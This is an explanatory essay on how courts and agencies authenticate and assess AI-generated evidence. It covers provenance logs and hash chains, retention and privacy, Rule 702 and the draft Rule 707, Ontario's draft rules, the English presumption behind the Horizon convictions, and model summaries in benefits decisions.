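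Canadian law distinguishes more clearly between the authenticity of an electronic document and the truth of its contents. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a party can authenticate the document and satisfy the best-evidence rule without proving that the contents are true. Authentication requires evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it purports to be. The separate best-evidence rule traditionally required the original document, but a party can satisfy it by proving the integrity of the system that recorded or stored the electronic document.

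### Draft Rule 901(c) on fabricated items

The low threshold also worries people who fear convincing fakes. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) carries the abstract of a forthcoming paper that questions whether judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the present rules to work. Under the committee's working draft of Rule 901(c), a party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The proponent would then have to convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The printout with a 40 percent chance of being genuine would fail at the second step.

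The committee has not approved the draft. In May 2026 it concluded that an amendment was not warranted for now, partly because courts had seen few disputes. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a survey of challenges can't count the fakes that nobody questioned. The committee returned to the subject on October 15, when an OpenAI policy lawyer told it that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future.

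Draft Rule 901(c) would rarely affect a chatbot's answer, because it covers fabrications made with generative AI. A printout that a party openly presents as AI output is not a fabrication, and a litigant who edits the words on a chat page before taking a screenshot has made a fake without using generative AI. The reporter has, however, proposed a list of warning signs that would be useful in either case, including missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. A proponent who has kept a full log can answer such suspicions.

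### What the record should contain

A provenance record stores information about how a model produced an answer. No federal evidence rule specifies what it must contain, but the draft note to Rule 707 would have judges review what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. The table shows a possible record, with invented entries, for the query that Charles Ranson, the expert in *Weber*, could not remember.

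| Field | Invented entry for Ranson's query | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and conversation | "What would $250,000 put into the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund on December 31, 2004 have been worth on January 31, 2021, after fund fees and before tax?", with the full reply | Ranson for what he typed and saw; Microsoft for what reached the model |
| System instructions | The complete hidden text that Copilot received before the question | Microsoft |
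| Model version | The dated identifier of the model that wrote the reply | Microsoft, or the developer that supplied the model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; no fixed random seed | Microsoft |
| Tools and their outputs | One web search, with results; one short program, with its code and total | Microsoft |
| Retrieved sources | A page of monthly fund returns, with a saved copy and the date of retrieval | Microsoft for the retrieval; the fund company for the returns |
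| Time | March 4, 2024, 15:02:31 UTC | Microsoft's server clock |
| Hash | A 64-character code computed from all the fields above | Anyone who recomputes it |

The first field has to cover the whole conversation because a model normally receives the earlier messages along with the latest one. It should also include uploaded files and any notes about the user that the product carried over from previous chats. Users often don't see these notes and so can't testify about them.

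System instructions are text that the deployer places ahead of the user's question. An instruction to keep replies short might lead the model to omit a caveat, and one to prefer a particular data provider might change a figure it gives. Companies often treat these instructions as trade secrets, but a court can let the other side's lawyers read them under an order that forbids wider disclosure.

A product name such as Copilot doesn't identify the model version, because companies replace the model behind a product and some products send different questions to different models. Asking the model for its version doesn't help much. Unless the deployer has supplied the version, the model's answer comes from its training text, most of which predates that version and may name an older one. The model also has no direct access to the temperature, because the software applies that setting after the model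 has computed its scores. The record's entries for version and temperature should therefore come from the deployer's logs. A deployer that rents its model from another company may need that company to supply them.

The log should store what each tool or source returned, not just that the model used it. Web pages change, so a link alone may lead the other side to different numbers. An empty field is also informative. If Ranson's record had shown no search and no program, the court would have known that Copilot wrote a dollar figure without looking up the returns or running a calculation.

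With this record, Ranson could have told the court what he typed and which data Copilot used. The prompt and the program would have shown how the calculation accounted for fees and tax. He still could not have explained how Copilot works or how often it makes mistakes, which are matters for the expert-reliability test. But the other side could have redone the calculation from the fund returns. Similar records of the court's own three queries would have shown whether Copilot used different models or data each time, or whether the only difference was random sampling.

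### What a hash can show

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length code computed from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing $949,070.97 to $949,070.98 in the file gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find another file with the same hash. Certificates under Rule 902(14) usually rely on matching hashes to show that a copy is identical to the original.

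A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. It can't show that the file was complete or true at that moment, and a deployer that controls both the log and the hash could change both. One remedy is to give the user the hash along with the answer, or to send it to an outside time-stamping service. A deployer can also chain its entries. If *h*ₙ is the hash stored with entry *n*, H is the hashing method and ‖ means that one text follows another, then

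*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

In a hash-chained log, each hash depends on all the entries before it. If someone alters or removes entry 40, the hashes from that point on no longer match. A deployer could hide the change by recomputing the chain, unless an outsider already holds a later hash. The chain also doesn't reveal an exchange that the software never logged.

### How records fail

Even a complete record may not let anyone repeat a query, because companies retire old models. The other side can still read what happened but can no longer vary the prompt to see how easily the answer changes. A proponent who expects a dispute should therefore run those tests, or let the opponent run them, while the model is still available. Companies also update models without announcing it or changing the product's name, so a lawyer who reruns the prompt a year later may be testing a different model without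 knowing it.

Screenshots are poor substitutes for logs. They usually omit the hidden instructions, the model version and the settings, and they may show only the last part of a long conversation. A browser's built-in tools let anyone rewrite the text on a page before capturing it. A screenshot can still pass Rule 901(a) if the person who took it testifies that it is genuine.

Deletion is harder to remedy. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have kept electronic information for a lawsuit, didn't take reasonable steps to keep it and cannot replace it. The judge can order measures to repair the harm, but may tell jurors to assume the lost material was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. The duty to keep information begins when the party should expect a lawsuit. If a chatbot deletes its logs every 30 days and the dispute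 begins in the third month, the rule provides no remedy for the logs already deleted.

Invented citations are also dangerous because they make an answer look well documented. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on deepfakes in elections, the state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting, and that it had probably filled in placeholders he had left for citations. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino found the explanation plausible but excluded the declaration because the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court. She also refused to let the state file a corrected version.

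Nobody disputed that the declaration was Hancock's, so authentication could not have caught the error. A sources field might have caught it if the deployer's software had filled it in. The software would list only pages it had retrieved, so a cited article with no matching entry would need checking. If the model had written the list, it could have included the same invented articles. The court could also have used the log to check whether the placeholders caused the error, instead of relying on Hancock's account.

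### The Justice Department's memorandum

Companies now have another reason to keep such records. The Department of Justice (2026) announced a December 3 memorandum with guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. Robinson reports that the memorandum itself includes sample questions about whether independent staff can reconstruct an AI agent's actions across the company's own systems and those of third parties, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Robinson gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight without any employee input.

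Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that prosecutors may credit a sensible compliance program even if it failed to prevent misconduct. But a company that cannot reconstruct what its system did will find it harder to show that its program worked. This gives companies an incentive to keep good logs, but it doesn't directly help a tenant or a trustee in a civil case.

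The memorandum also covers human decisions and warnings, which the table above leaves out. Prosecutors will look at these as well as the system's behaviour. If an answer affected a business decision, the company would therefore want to record who reviewed the answer, what they knew about its weaknesses and whether they changed it.

### Retention against privacy

There are good reasons to delete chat logs. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and a stored conversation can reach the police, a hacker or an opponent in court. In *Heppner*, the claim of attorney-client privilege failed partly because Anthropic had the right to collect and share conversations. In May 2025, the judge handling evidence disputes in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations deleted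 by users, most of whom had no connection with the lawsuit.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose of the processing requires, but the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Six months may be enough to investigate an incident, but many lawsuits begin later.

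The case for keeping logs is strongest when the answer affects someone other than the user. An applicant whose file contains a wrong summary never agreed to the log's deletion and may have no other way to show how the error arose. Federal agencies do not always have to keep this evidence. A National Archives memo says that using AI does not "in and of itself" create a federal record, and FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* explains that the retention rules need not cover AI used for "personal convenience". The National Archives' criteria for whether AI materials are records include whether the agency relied on them in making a decision and whether it shared them.

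These criteria work well for a summary that goes into the file but are less clear when a caseworker reads a summary, writes her own note and discards the summary. If the summary omitted a medical report, the note may omit it too, and nobody can trace the omission back to the summary. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that create no records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. For decisions about individuals, reading a summary instead of the documents behind it should count as reliance.

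Under a zero-retention contract, the provider keeps no prompts or answers, but a hospital, bank or agency that uses the model can still log them on its own servers, under its own privacy rules. The Justice Department recognises this in its memorandum, which tells prosecutors to ask whether a company that chose zero retention kept other evidence. The organisation would still need the provider to return the model version and settings with each answer.

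Consumers have a harder time because they have no servers of their own. One compromise is for the user to keep the full conversation while the deployer keeps only the version, the settings, the time and a hash of the conversation. The hash does not reveal the text, but someone could use it to test guesses at a short message, so the deployer should add a long random string before computing the hash and give that string to the user. If the user later needs to prove what the chatbot wrote, they can produce the file and the deployer can confirm that it matches the hash. This protects privacy well, but an opponent in a dispute cannot get the conversation if the user has deleted it. A deployer whose product drafts material for official decisions should therefore not rely on this arrangement.

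### Models that run on the user's own computer

Some people run models on their own machines, where no company keeps a log. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested what investigators can recover from LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, three programs for running models locally. Murtuza ran the same ten prompts through each program on both Windows and Linux, shut the computer down normally and searched a copy of the disk.

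LM Studio saved every prompt and answer, with times, model names and settings. Ollama saved all the prompts typed at its command line but none of the answers, and its history file did not include prompts sent by other programs. With llama.cpp, prompts included in the command that started the program stayed in the computer's command history, but nothing typed during an interactive session remained on the disk. Copying the computer's working memory before the program closes may be the only way to recover those prompts. Murtuza assumed the owner had not encrypted the disk or securely erased files, so an owner who did either could leave less evidence.

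One advantage of a local model over an online product is that the model is a file that stays the same until someone replaces it, and its hash can identify the exact version. An opponent who receives the file, the prompt and the settings can run the model again years later, even if its developer has stopped distributing it. The conversation log is less secure. LM Studio stores chats as readable text that the computer's owner can edit, so a hash that an investigator computes after seizing the machine cannot rule out earlier edits.

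## Expert reliability and proof that the method works for the question asked

A complete log would have shown the court in *Weber* what Charles Ranson asked Copilot and which data it used, but not how often Copilot gets such calculations wrong. Courts have faced this problem with human experts for a century, because jurors can rarely tell from a specialist's testimony whether the method works. American courts use two main tests for expert methods, and both can apply to an expert who relies on a model.

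### *Frye*, *Daubert* and Rule 702

In 1923 James Frye, appealing a murder conviction in Washington, argued that the jury should have heard from a psychologist whose blood-pressure test suggested Frye was telling the truth. The appeals court disagreed, holding that a technique must first have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". New York, Illinois and several other states still use this standard. Judges who apply it don't have to evaluate the science themselves, only find out what specialists think of it.

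The *Frye* test, which requires general acceptance in the relevant field, works poorly for language models. Even if Ranson had proved that his field accepts tools like Copilot for drafting reports, that would not have shown that anyone had checked whether those tools calculate fund returns correctly. Acceptance also takes time, because specialists have to test a method, publish the results and argue about them. Companies replace their models so often that a version may no longer be available by the time a field accepts it.

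The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts in 1993. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two families blamed a drug for morning sickness for their children's birth defects, and the Court made trial judges responsible for checking that scientific testimony is reliable. It suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
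- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the field generally accepts it

A judge can give these factors different weights or add others. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger, and an expert who had examined the tyre by eye and touch blamed a defect. The Court accepted that experts can learn a good deal from inspecting tyres, but found that the trial judge had reasonably doubted whether this expert's method could reliably establish why this tyre had failed. Similarly, proof that a model is good at finance would not show that it can calculate the loss to a particular trust.

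Rule 702 sets four requirements for expert testimony. Since 2023 its text has stated that the proponent must show that each is more likely than not to be met. A 40 percent chance that a method is reliable is therefore not enough, although a 40 percent chance that a printout is genuine may be enough to authenticate it. The table restates each requirement as a question about a model.

| Requirement of Rule 702 | Question about a model's answer | The Copilot figure in *Weber* |
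|---|---|---|
| (a) The opinion will help the judge or jury | Does the answer add anything they could not easily work out themselves? | Very little, since the fund's returns are public |
| (b) It rests on sufficient facts or data | Did the prompt, files and retrieved sources contain what the answer needed? | Unknown, because Ranson could not recall his prompt or Copilot's sources |
| (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods | What did someone test this version on, how often was it wrong, and who checked? | Nobody offered a test |
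| (d) It applies them reliably to the facts of the case | How similar were the test questions to this one, and did the user run the model the way the tester did? | With no test, there was nothing to compare |

### Experts who have a model do the reading

An expert's qualifications do not make a model's output reliable. Suppose an economist has a model read 20,000 customer complaints and mark those that blame a faulty battery, and then testifies that 31 percent of them do. The economist can defend the arithmetic, but the 31 percent depends on how well the model marked the complaints. To test that, the economist could have two people mark a few hundred randomly chosen complaints without seeing the model's marks, and report how often they agreed with the model and with each other.

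Parties in lawsuits who use software to review documents commonly sample the ones it rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. A federal magistrate judge approved computer-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. The same check would work in the New Haven pollution case, where the historian Naomi Oreskes's team had GPT-4o pick out the documents worth her attention. Someone could read a random sample of the documents the model left off its lists to estimate how many relevant ones it omitted, even though nobody saved the experimental prompts.

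None of this can happen if the other side doesn't know that the expert used a model. In England and Wales, a working group of the Civil Justice Council has recommended adding a declaration about AI use to expert evidence, to help the court and the opposing parties test it (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). A declaration would alert them to the economist's grading, but they would still need the results of the check on the sample.

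### Why a general benchmark score is not enough

AI companies publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A proponent might offer such a score as evidence of the error rate that *Daubert* mentions. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 benchmark questions wrong, an overall error rate of 5 percent. If 20 of the 1,000 questions concern investment returns, the 50 wrong answers could include 12 of those 20. The model's error rate on the kind of question in *Weber* would then be 60 percent.

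A model's reliability can differ sharply from one legal task to another. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues reported that the same model gave false answers 58 percent of the time when asked specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases. Models have improved greatly since then, so that figure is a poor guide to how a current product performs. But a lawyer who relied on the exam result in 2023 would have badly misjudged the risk of asking GPT-4 about a case.

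The mix of cases matters even when the test covers the right task. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95 percent of the emails that mention a defect and 95 percent of those that do not. A company runs it on 10,000 emails, of which 100 mention the defect. The model flags 95 of those 100 but also 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16 percent of the 590 flagged emails mention the defect. In a test set where half the emails mention the defect, 95 percent of the flagged emails would mention it. A disclosure should therefore state the rate of each kind of error separately and describe the mix of cases in the test.

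Forensic scientists have had a similar argument over software that interprets DNA from several people, the kind of software that the court in *Weber* contrasted with Copilot. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that the published studies supported such programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. A court cannot infer from good results within those limits how the same program performs on a mixture from five people. Language models need limits of this kind even more, because users can ask them about anything.

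### The gap behind Rule 707

Rule 702 governs witnesses, so if an expert uses facial recognition software to identify a robber, the judge has to check the method. If the prosecution instead calls an employee who ran the software but knows nothing about how it works, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, although the jury hears the same conclusion. With a certificate under Rule 902(13), the prosecution might not need a witness.

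The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules spent three years studying whether the existing rules could deal with AI evidence. It drafted a new Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, which covers every kind of expert and which it had changed only in 2023. The judiciary published the draft for comment in August 2025. The draft required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to the same evidence coming from a witness. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

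Under this draft, the tenant in the boiler example could not simply have handed in her chatbot's claim that an unheated flat falls below 50°F within a day, because a heating engineer would have to satisfy Rule 702 before telling a jury the same thing. The draft would not have affected the weather reading in the same answer, since a witness needs no expertise to report an official temperature.

### What the commenters disagreed about

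The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the deadline of February 16, 2026. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The comments came from plaintiffs' lawyers (the American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence*, 2026), civil liberties groups and business groups.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wanted the committee to act because they believed parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule, arguing that parties should not be able to use AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts.

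Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee in May that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that investigators use to extract data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but an AI tool that looks for patterns in that copy or infers relationships from it is doing an expert's work. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley professor who had proposed the idea of "black box" dangers, made the same distinction. She added that under current law a judge could let a lay witness present the tool's conclusion without a Rule 702 check.

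The Justice Department told the committee that it would prefer to have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that the problem of AI evidence without an expert had yet to appear in court, and argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611. Criminal defence lawyers were divided, but their national association, the NACDL (2026), also urged the committee to pause, citing the pace of technological change and the effect on decisions about life and liberty.

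Even if few such disputes have reached a judge, the problem may not be rare. Most federal prosecutions end in a guilty plea, so no judge rules on the evidence, and a defendant who doesn't know that software produced a conclusion cannot object to it. Rule 611 is also a weak substitute. It lets judges control how and in what order parties present evidence, but it sets no standard of reliability, so judges might differ on whether to demand an expert.

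Critics of the wording had a better case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market public-interest law firm, pointed out that "machine-generated evidence" literally includes a computer printout. Most commenters agreed that the term was too broad. Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her phrase is better because it would exclude a printed email but include an inference from a thousand emails.

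The foundation also argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule's text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence, though it applauded the rule's goals. Other critics feared that by setting requirements for AI output offered without an expert, the rule would create a route for such output. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about current law, but a rule can still make a practice more common by describing how to do it.

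Some commenters wanted a separate set of standards for AI. A witness at the January 15 hearing, in testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), objected that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee's reporter replied that, under separate standards, an expert who relied on AI would have to satisfy two different tests for one opinion. His reply is convincing as long as judges do the translating, for instance by treating a validation study as the main evidence of a reliable method.

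### The redraft of May 7, 2026

The committee considered three revised versions at its May meeting. The strictest would have required an expert both to establish reliability before the judge and to testify at trial. Another would have required an expert only to establish reliability. The members preferred a compromise under which the proponent must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The court could rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

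The redraft replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments, and spelled out the requirements of Rule 702 in its own text. It also required reasonable notice to the other side. Roth asked for a good-cause exception, because a party may not know before trial that it will need an expert. The rule would not cover facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a driving distance on Google Maps.

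The new definition also creates problems. Taken from a 2020 statute, it covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of human-defined objectives. That arguably includes a thermostat, but a chatbot's summary of a medical file is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, although the model writes it by repeatedly predicting the next token. Shapiro noted that the Justice Department uses a different definition.

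The draft note lists the system's records among the factors for judges to consider. Several of the other factors match the questions in the table above. A judge would ask whether the training data represents the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar enough circumstances. The judge would also ask whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it, for example through research licences. The opponent should also receive the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose.

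Independent access to a model matters because the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. If a company tests its model on ten kinds of legal question and publishes only the best three results, it may give a false impression of the model's overall reliability even though each result is accurate. An independent tester with access to the model can report results for all ten kinds.

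One weakness of the redraft is that a proponent could have an expert establish reliability before the judge and then give the jury only the output. Roth read the word "provide" as allowing even that expert to submit a written statement, as experts sometimes do now in pre-trial hearings. The opponent could call its own expert or point out inconsistent outputs, and the note suggests that the judge warn jurors against assuming that output is reliable because a machine produced it. A general warning does little to help jurors, for the same reason that Copilot's advice to check with experts did little to help. If jurors receive the output without a witness, they should also receive the error rate and its limits.

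### Whether a general-purpose model could qualify

Often nobody can explain how an AI system reached a particular result. The draft note attributes this to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself", which describes a language model poorly. Developers write the training program, and training adjusts billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody fully understands, so the court still lacks an explanation. Under the note, a judge should usually find that the proponent of an unexplainable process has not shown it to be reliable. But the proponent can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by establishing a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

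This exception makes sense because a good record is often better evidence that a method works than a good explanation is. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Experts can also offer a plausible explanation for a method that fails in practice.

The requirement to describe the training could still keep many litigants from using a model's answers as evidence. A computer scientist can explain generally how developers train language models, but a judge may want to know whether the training data represents the tenant's kind of building or the defendant's ethnic group, and companies rarely publish those details. An outside expert could not supply them, and a tenant with a chatbot printout could hardly make the developer disclose them. It would be better to let strong results on relevant cases make up for limited information about training,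 since those results measure how well the model answers the kind of question before the court.

Whether anyone can measure the error rate depends on the question. For the figure in *Weber*, a tester could check Copilot's answers about hundreds of other investments against published returns. A version of Copilot that writes and runs a program for the arithmetic might do very well. However, anyone who can calculate the right answers for that test can also calculate the one in dispute, so the court would not need Copilot. For the claim that the tenant's flat was unfit to live in, there may be no list of correct answers to test against, because fitness is partly a legal judgment that the court has to make.

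Validation is most useful between these extremes, when people can find the right answer but checking every item would cost too much, as with the 20,000 complaints or a thousand hours of recorded phone calls. People can check a sample, and the model's error rate on that sample is evidence of how reliable it is on the rest. Because the checked items come from the dispute itself, the court has much less reason to worry about whether the test resembles the case.

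A study of a model's error rate covers only the set-up that the tester ran. A different model version, hidden instruction or search tool may change the error rate, and so may the user's wording. If a tenant got her answer after twenty messages insisting that the landlord was lying, the court can learn little about that answer's reliability from a study of single neutral questions. So a general-purpose model cannot realistically qualify as a whole, and an ordinary chatbot conversation would almost never qualify. A deployer might qualify one product that runs a fixed model with fixed instructions on one kind of document, but it would need retesting after an update.

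The draft note does not define a "low" error rate, and no single number would suit every use. A model that misses 5 percent of relevant documents may be a good search tool, but a 5 percent chance of naming the wrong person is far too high for a criminal conviction that depends on the identification. The proponent should state the rate and let the judge decide whether it is low enough for the purpose.

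### The October meeting and after

The committee decided in May not to publish the redraft for another round of comment, and instead planned to hear from AI specialists and practising lawyers in the autumn. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice urged the committee to consider whether the AI rules were necessary and, if so, how to keep them workable for litigants and companies.

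The meeting took place in Boston on October 15, 2026. Law360 attributes the slow progress to concerns about burdens on litigators, technology that moves faster than rulemaking, and the difficulty of defining AI. Officials are now leaning toward shelving the project, and Rule 707 remains a draft with no legal force.

Even a quick revival would take years. The committee would have to publish any new text it approved for comment, and the rule would then need approval from the Standing Committee, which supervises the committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court. Congress could still block it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

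In the meantime, an expert who relies on a model has to satisfy Rule 702, while a party who offers the same output through a lay witness may not have to. Judges can still use the draft's factors as a checklist and ask the proponent for a validation study, but litigants cannot count on them to do so.

### Ontario's draft rules

*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes a draft rule that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has sent to the attorney general. When a party acknowledges that AI produced some of its evidence, the court could require that party to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and prompts, and evidence that the output is valid and reliable. The committee is particularly concerned about unrepresentative data and about discrimination that human rights law prohibits. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee,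 expected revised text in November.

Ontario's draft rule and Rule 707 have different triggers. The federal redraft applies only when no expert presents the output and the output resembles expert opinion. Ontario's rule would apply because AI produced the material, so a judge would not first have to decide if a chatbot's summary counts as an opinion. This broader rule could also reach routine material, although the judge would have discretion over what to demand. The draft also covers AI material that a party has not acknowledged, such as a deepfake. Once a court finds that material is undisclosed AI content, the court would presume the material inadmissible.

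Ontario is more cautious about disclosing prompts than the federal court in Connecticut, which ordered the foundation to hand over its expert's prompts. Prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the Ontario draft gives the other side no automatic right to them. But Lauwers warned that a judge may refuse to admit the output if the party withholds its prompts, because a prompt can distort an answer. His example is a request to compare an employee's *lack* of productivity, rather than productivity, with that of colleagues.

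The requirement to identify training data will be hard to meet for the same reason as under the federal note. An Ontario judge could reasonably accept the model's name and a good test on similar questions instead. If judges insisted on the training data, parties could use very few commercial models as evidence, however well those models performed.

### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

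English criminal courts, by contrast, assume that a computer worked properly until someone produces evidence that it did not, a common-law rule described in the government's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The prosecution does not have to present a test or an error rate until the defence has raised a real doubt. A 1984 statute required anyone offering a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 after the Law Commission criticised it as impractical.

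Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the subpostmasters who ran local branches could not explain them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon (Mayer Brown, 2025). Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

The presumption's role in those convictions is less clear than politicians often suggest. A government press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, connects the two directly. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Its effect was probably indirect. If everyone in court assumes that a computer works, the defendant has to prove that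 it doesn't, using evidence that the other side holds. Fujitsu kept a log of known Horizon errors, which the subpostmasters did not have when they went on trial.

Reform has been slow. The call for evidence opened in January 2025. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE, in *Victims and Courts Bill*, supported an amendment that would have set admissibility requirements for computer evidence in criminal cases. The amendment's supporters argued in the debates that AI makes the presumption even more dangerous (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The presumption was still in place in March, when Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that he thought the government had put the issue in the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

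The English courts' presumption that a computer was operating properly is even less suitable for a language model than it was for the Horizon accounting system. When an accounting system produces a wrong total, something has malfunctioned. A language model can invent a court case while its software works as designed, because the same sampling process produces its true and false sentences. A court could therefore correctly presume that the model was operating properly and still have no reason to believe its answer.

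## Agencies and police reports, where evidence rules are looser

The expert-reliability test protects people only if a judge applies it before anyone relies on the evidence, and many official decisions have no such stage. A benefits official, for example, decides from the whole file, including pages that a court might have excluded. If a model wrote one of those pages, a disclosure may be the only thing that prompts the official or the claimant to check it.

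### The administrative standard and *Richardson v. Perales*

Section 556(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, reprinted in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, lets US federal agencies receive any oral or documentary evidence in formal hearings. It requires them to exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious, so they can admit hearsay. An agency's order must still rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence", but that is a low standard. Substantial evidence means more than a scintilla, and enough that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate. A court reviewing the decision asks whether the record contains that much evidence, not whether the agency was right. Even uncorroborated hearsay can be enough if the circumstances make it believable, as the Federal Circuit confirmed in *Noffke v. Defense* (2020).

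The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales, a truck driver, hurt his back at work and claimed disability benefits. His own doctor testified that he was permanently disabled. The evidence against him was mainly unsworn reports by doctors who did not testify, one of whom wrote that Perales was "obviously holding back". Another doctor, who had never examined him, explained the reports at the hearing. The hearing examiner rejected the claim. The lower courts thought written reports could not outweigh live testimony, but the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three.

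The Court held that a written report can support a decision against a claimant if a licensed physician examined the claimant, wrote the report and kept to findings within his or her competence. The claimant must also have had, but not used, the right to subpoena the physician (to have the agency order the physician to attend and answer questions). Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought that cross-examining the doctors was essential to a full and fair disclosure of the facts.

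### A model's summary under the *Perales* conditions

Suppose a benefits agency has a model summarise 600 pages of a claimant's medical records. The summary includes the sentence "There is no objective evidence of nerve damage", and an official quotes it when refusing the claim. The table compares this summary with the reports in *Perales*.

| What the Court relied on | The model's summary |
|---|---|
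| A licensed doctor wrote each report within a specialty | The model has no licence; a good test on similar files is the nearest substitute |
| Each doctor had examined Perales | The model has only processed what others wrote |
| The reports gave detailed findings from accepted tests | The summary may be detailed and still misstate the records; page references would let a reader check |
| The doctors had no stake in the result | This depends on the system instructions, which might tell the model to look for grounds to refuse |
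| Five specialists worked independently and did not contradict one another | Several runs of one model are not independent |
| Perales could inspect the reports before the hearing | The agency can arrange this if it files the summary and labels it |
| Perales could have subpoenaed the authors | Nobody can question the model, but a claimant could question the official and ask for the records |
| Live medical testimony at every hearing would cost too much | Source pages and stored logs cost little to hand over |

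The independence condition is easy to misjudge. If five doctors each had a 20 percent chance of missing nerve damage, and their mistakes were unrelated, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Five runs of the same model could all miss it for the same reason, such as a badly scanned page, so their agreement may add almost nothing to the evidence from a single run.

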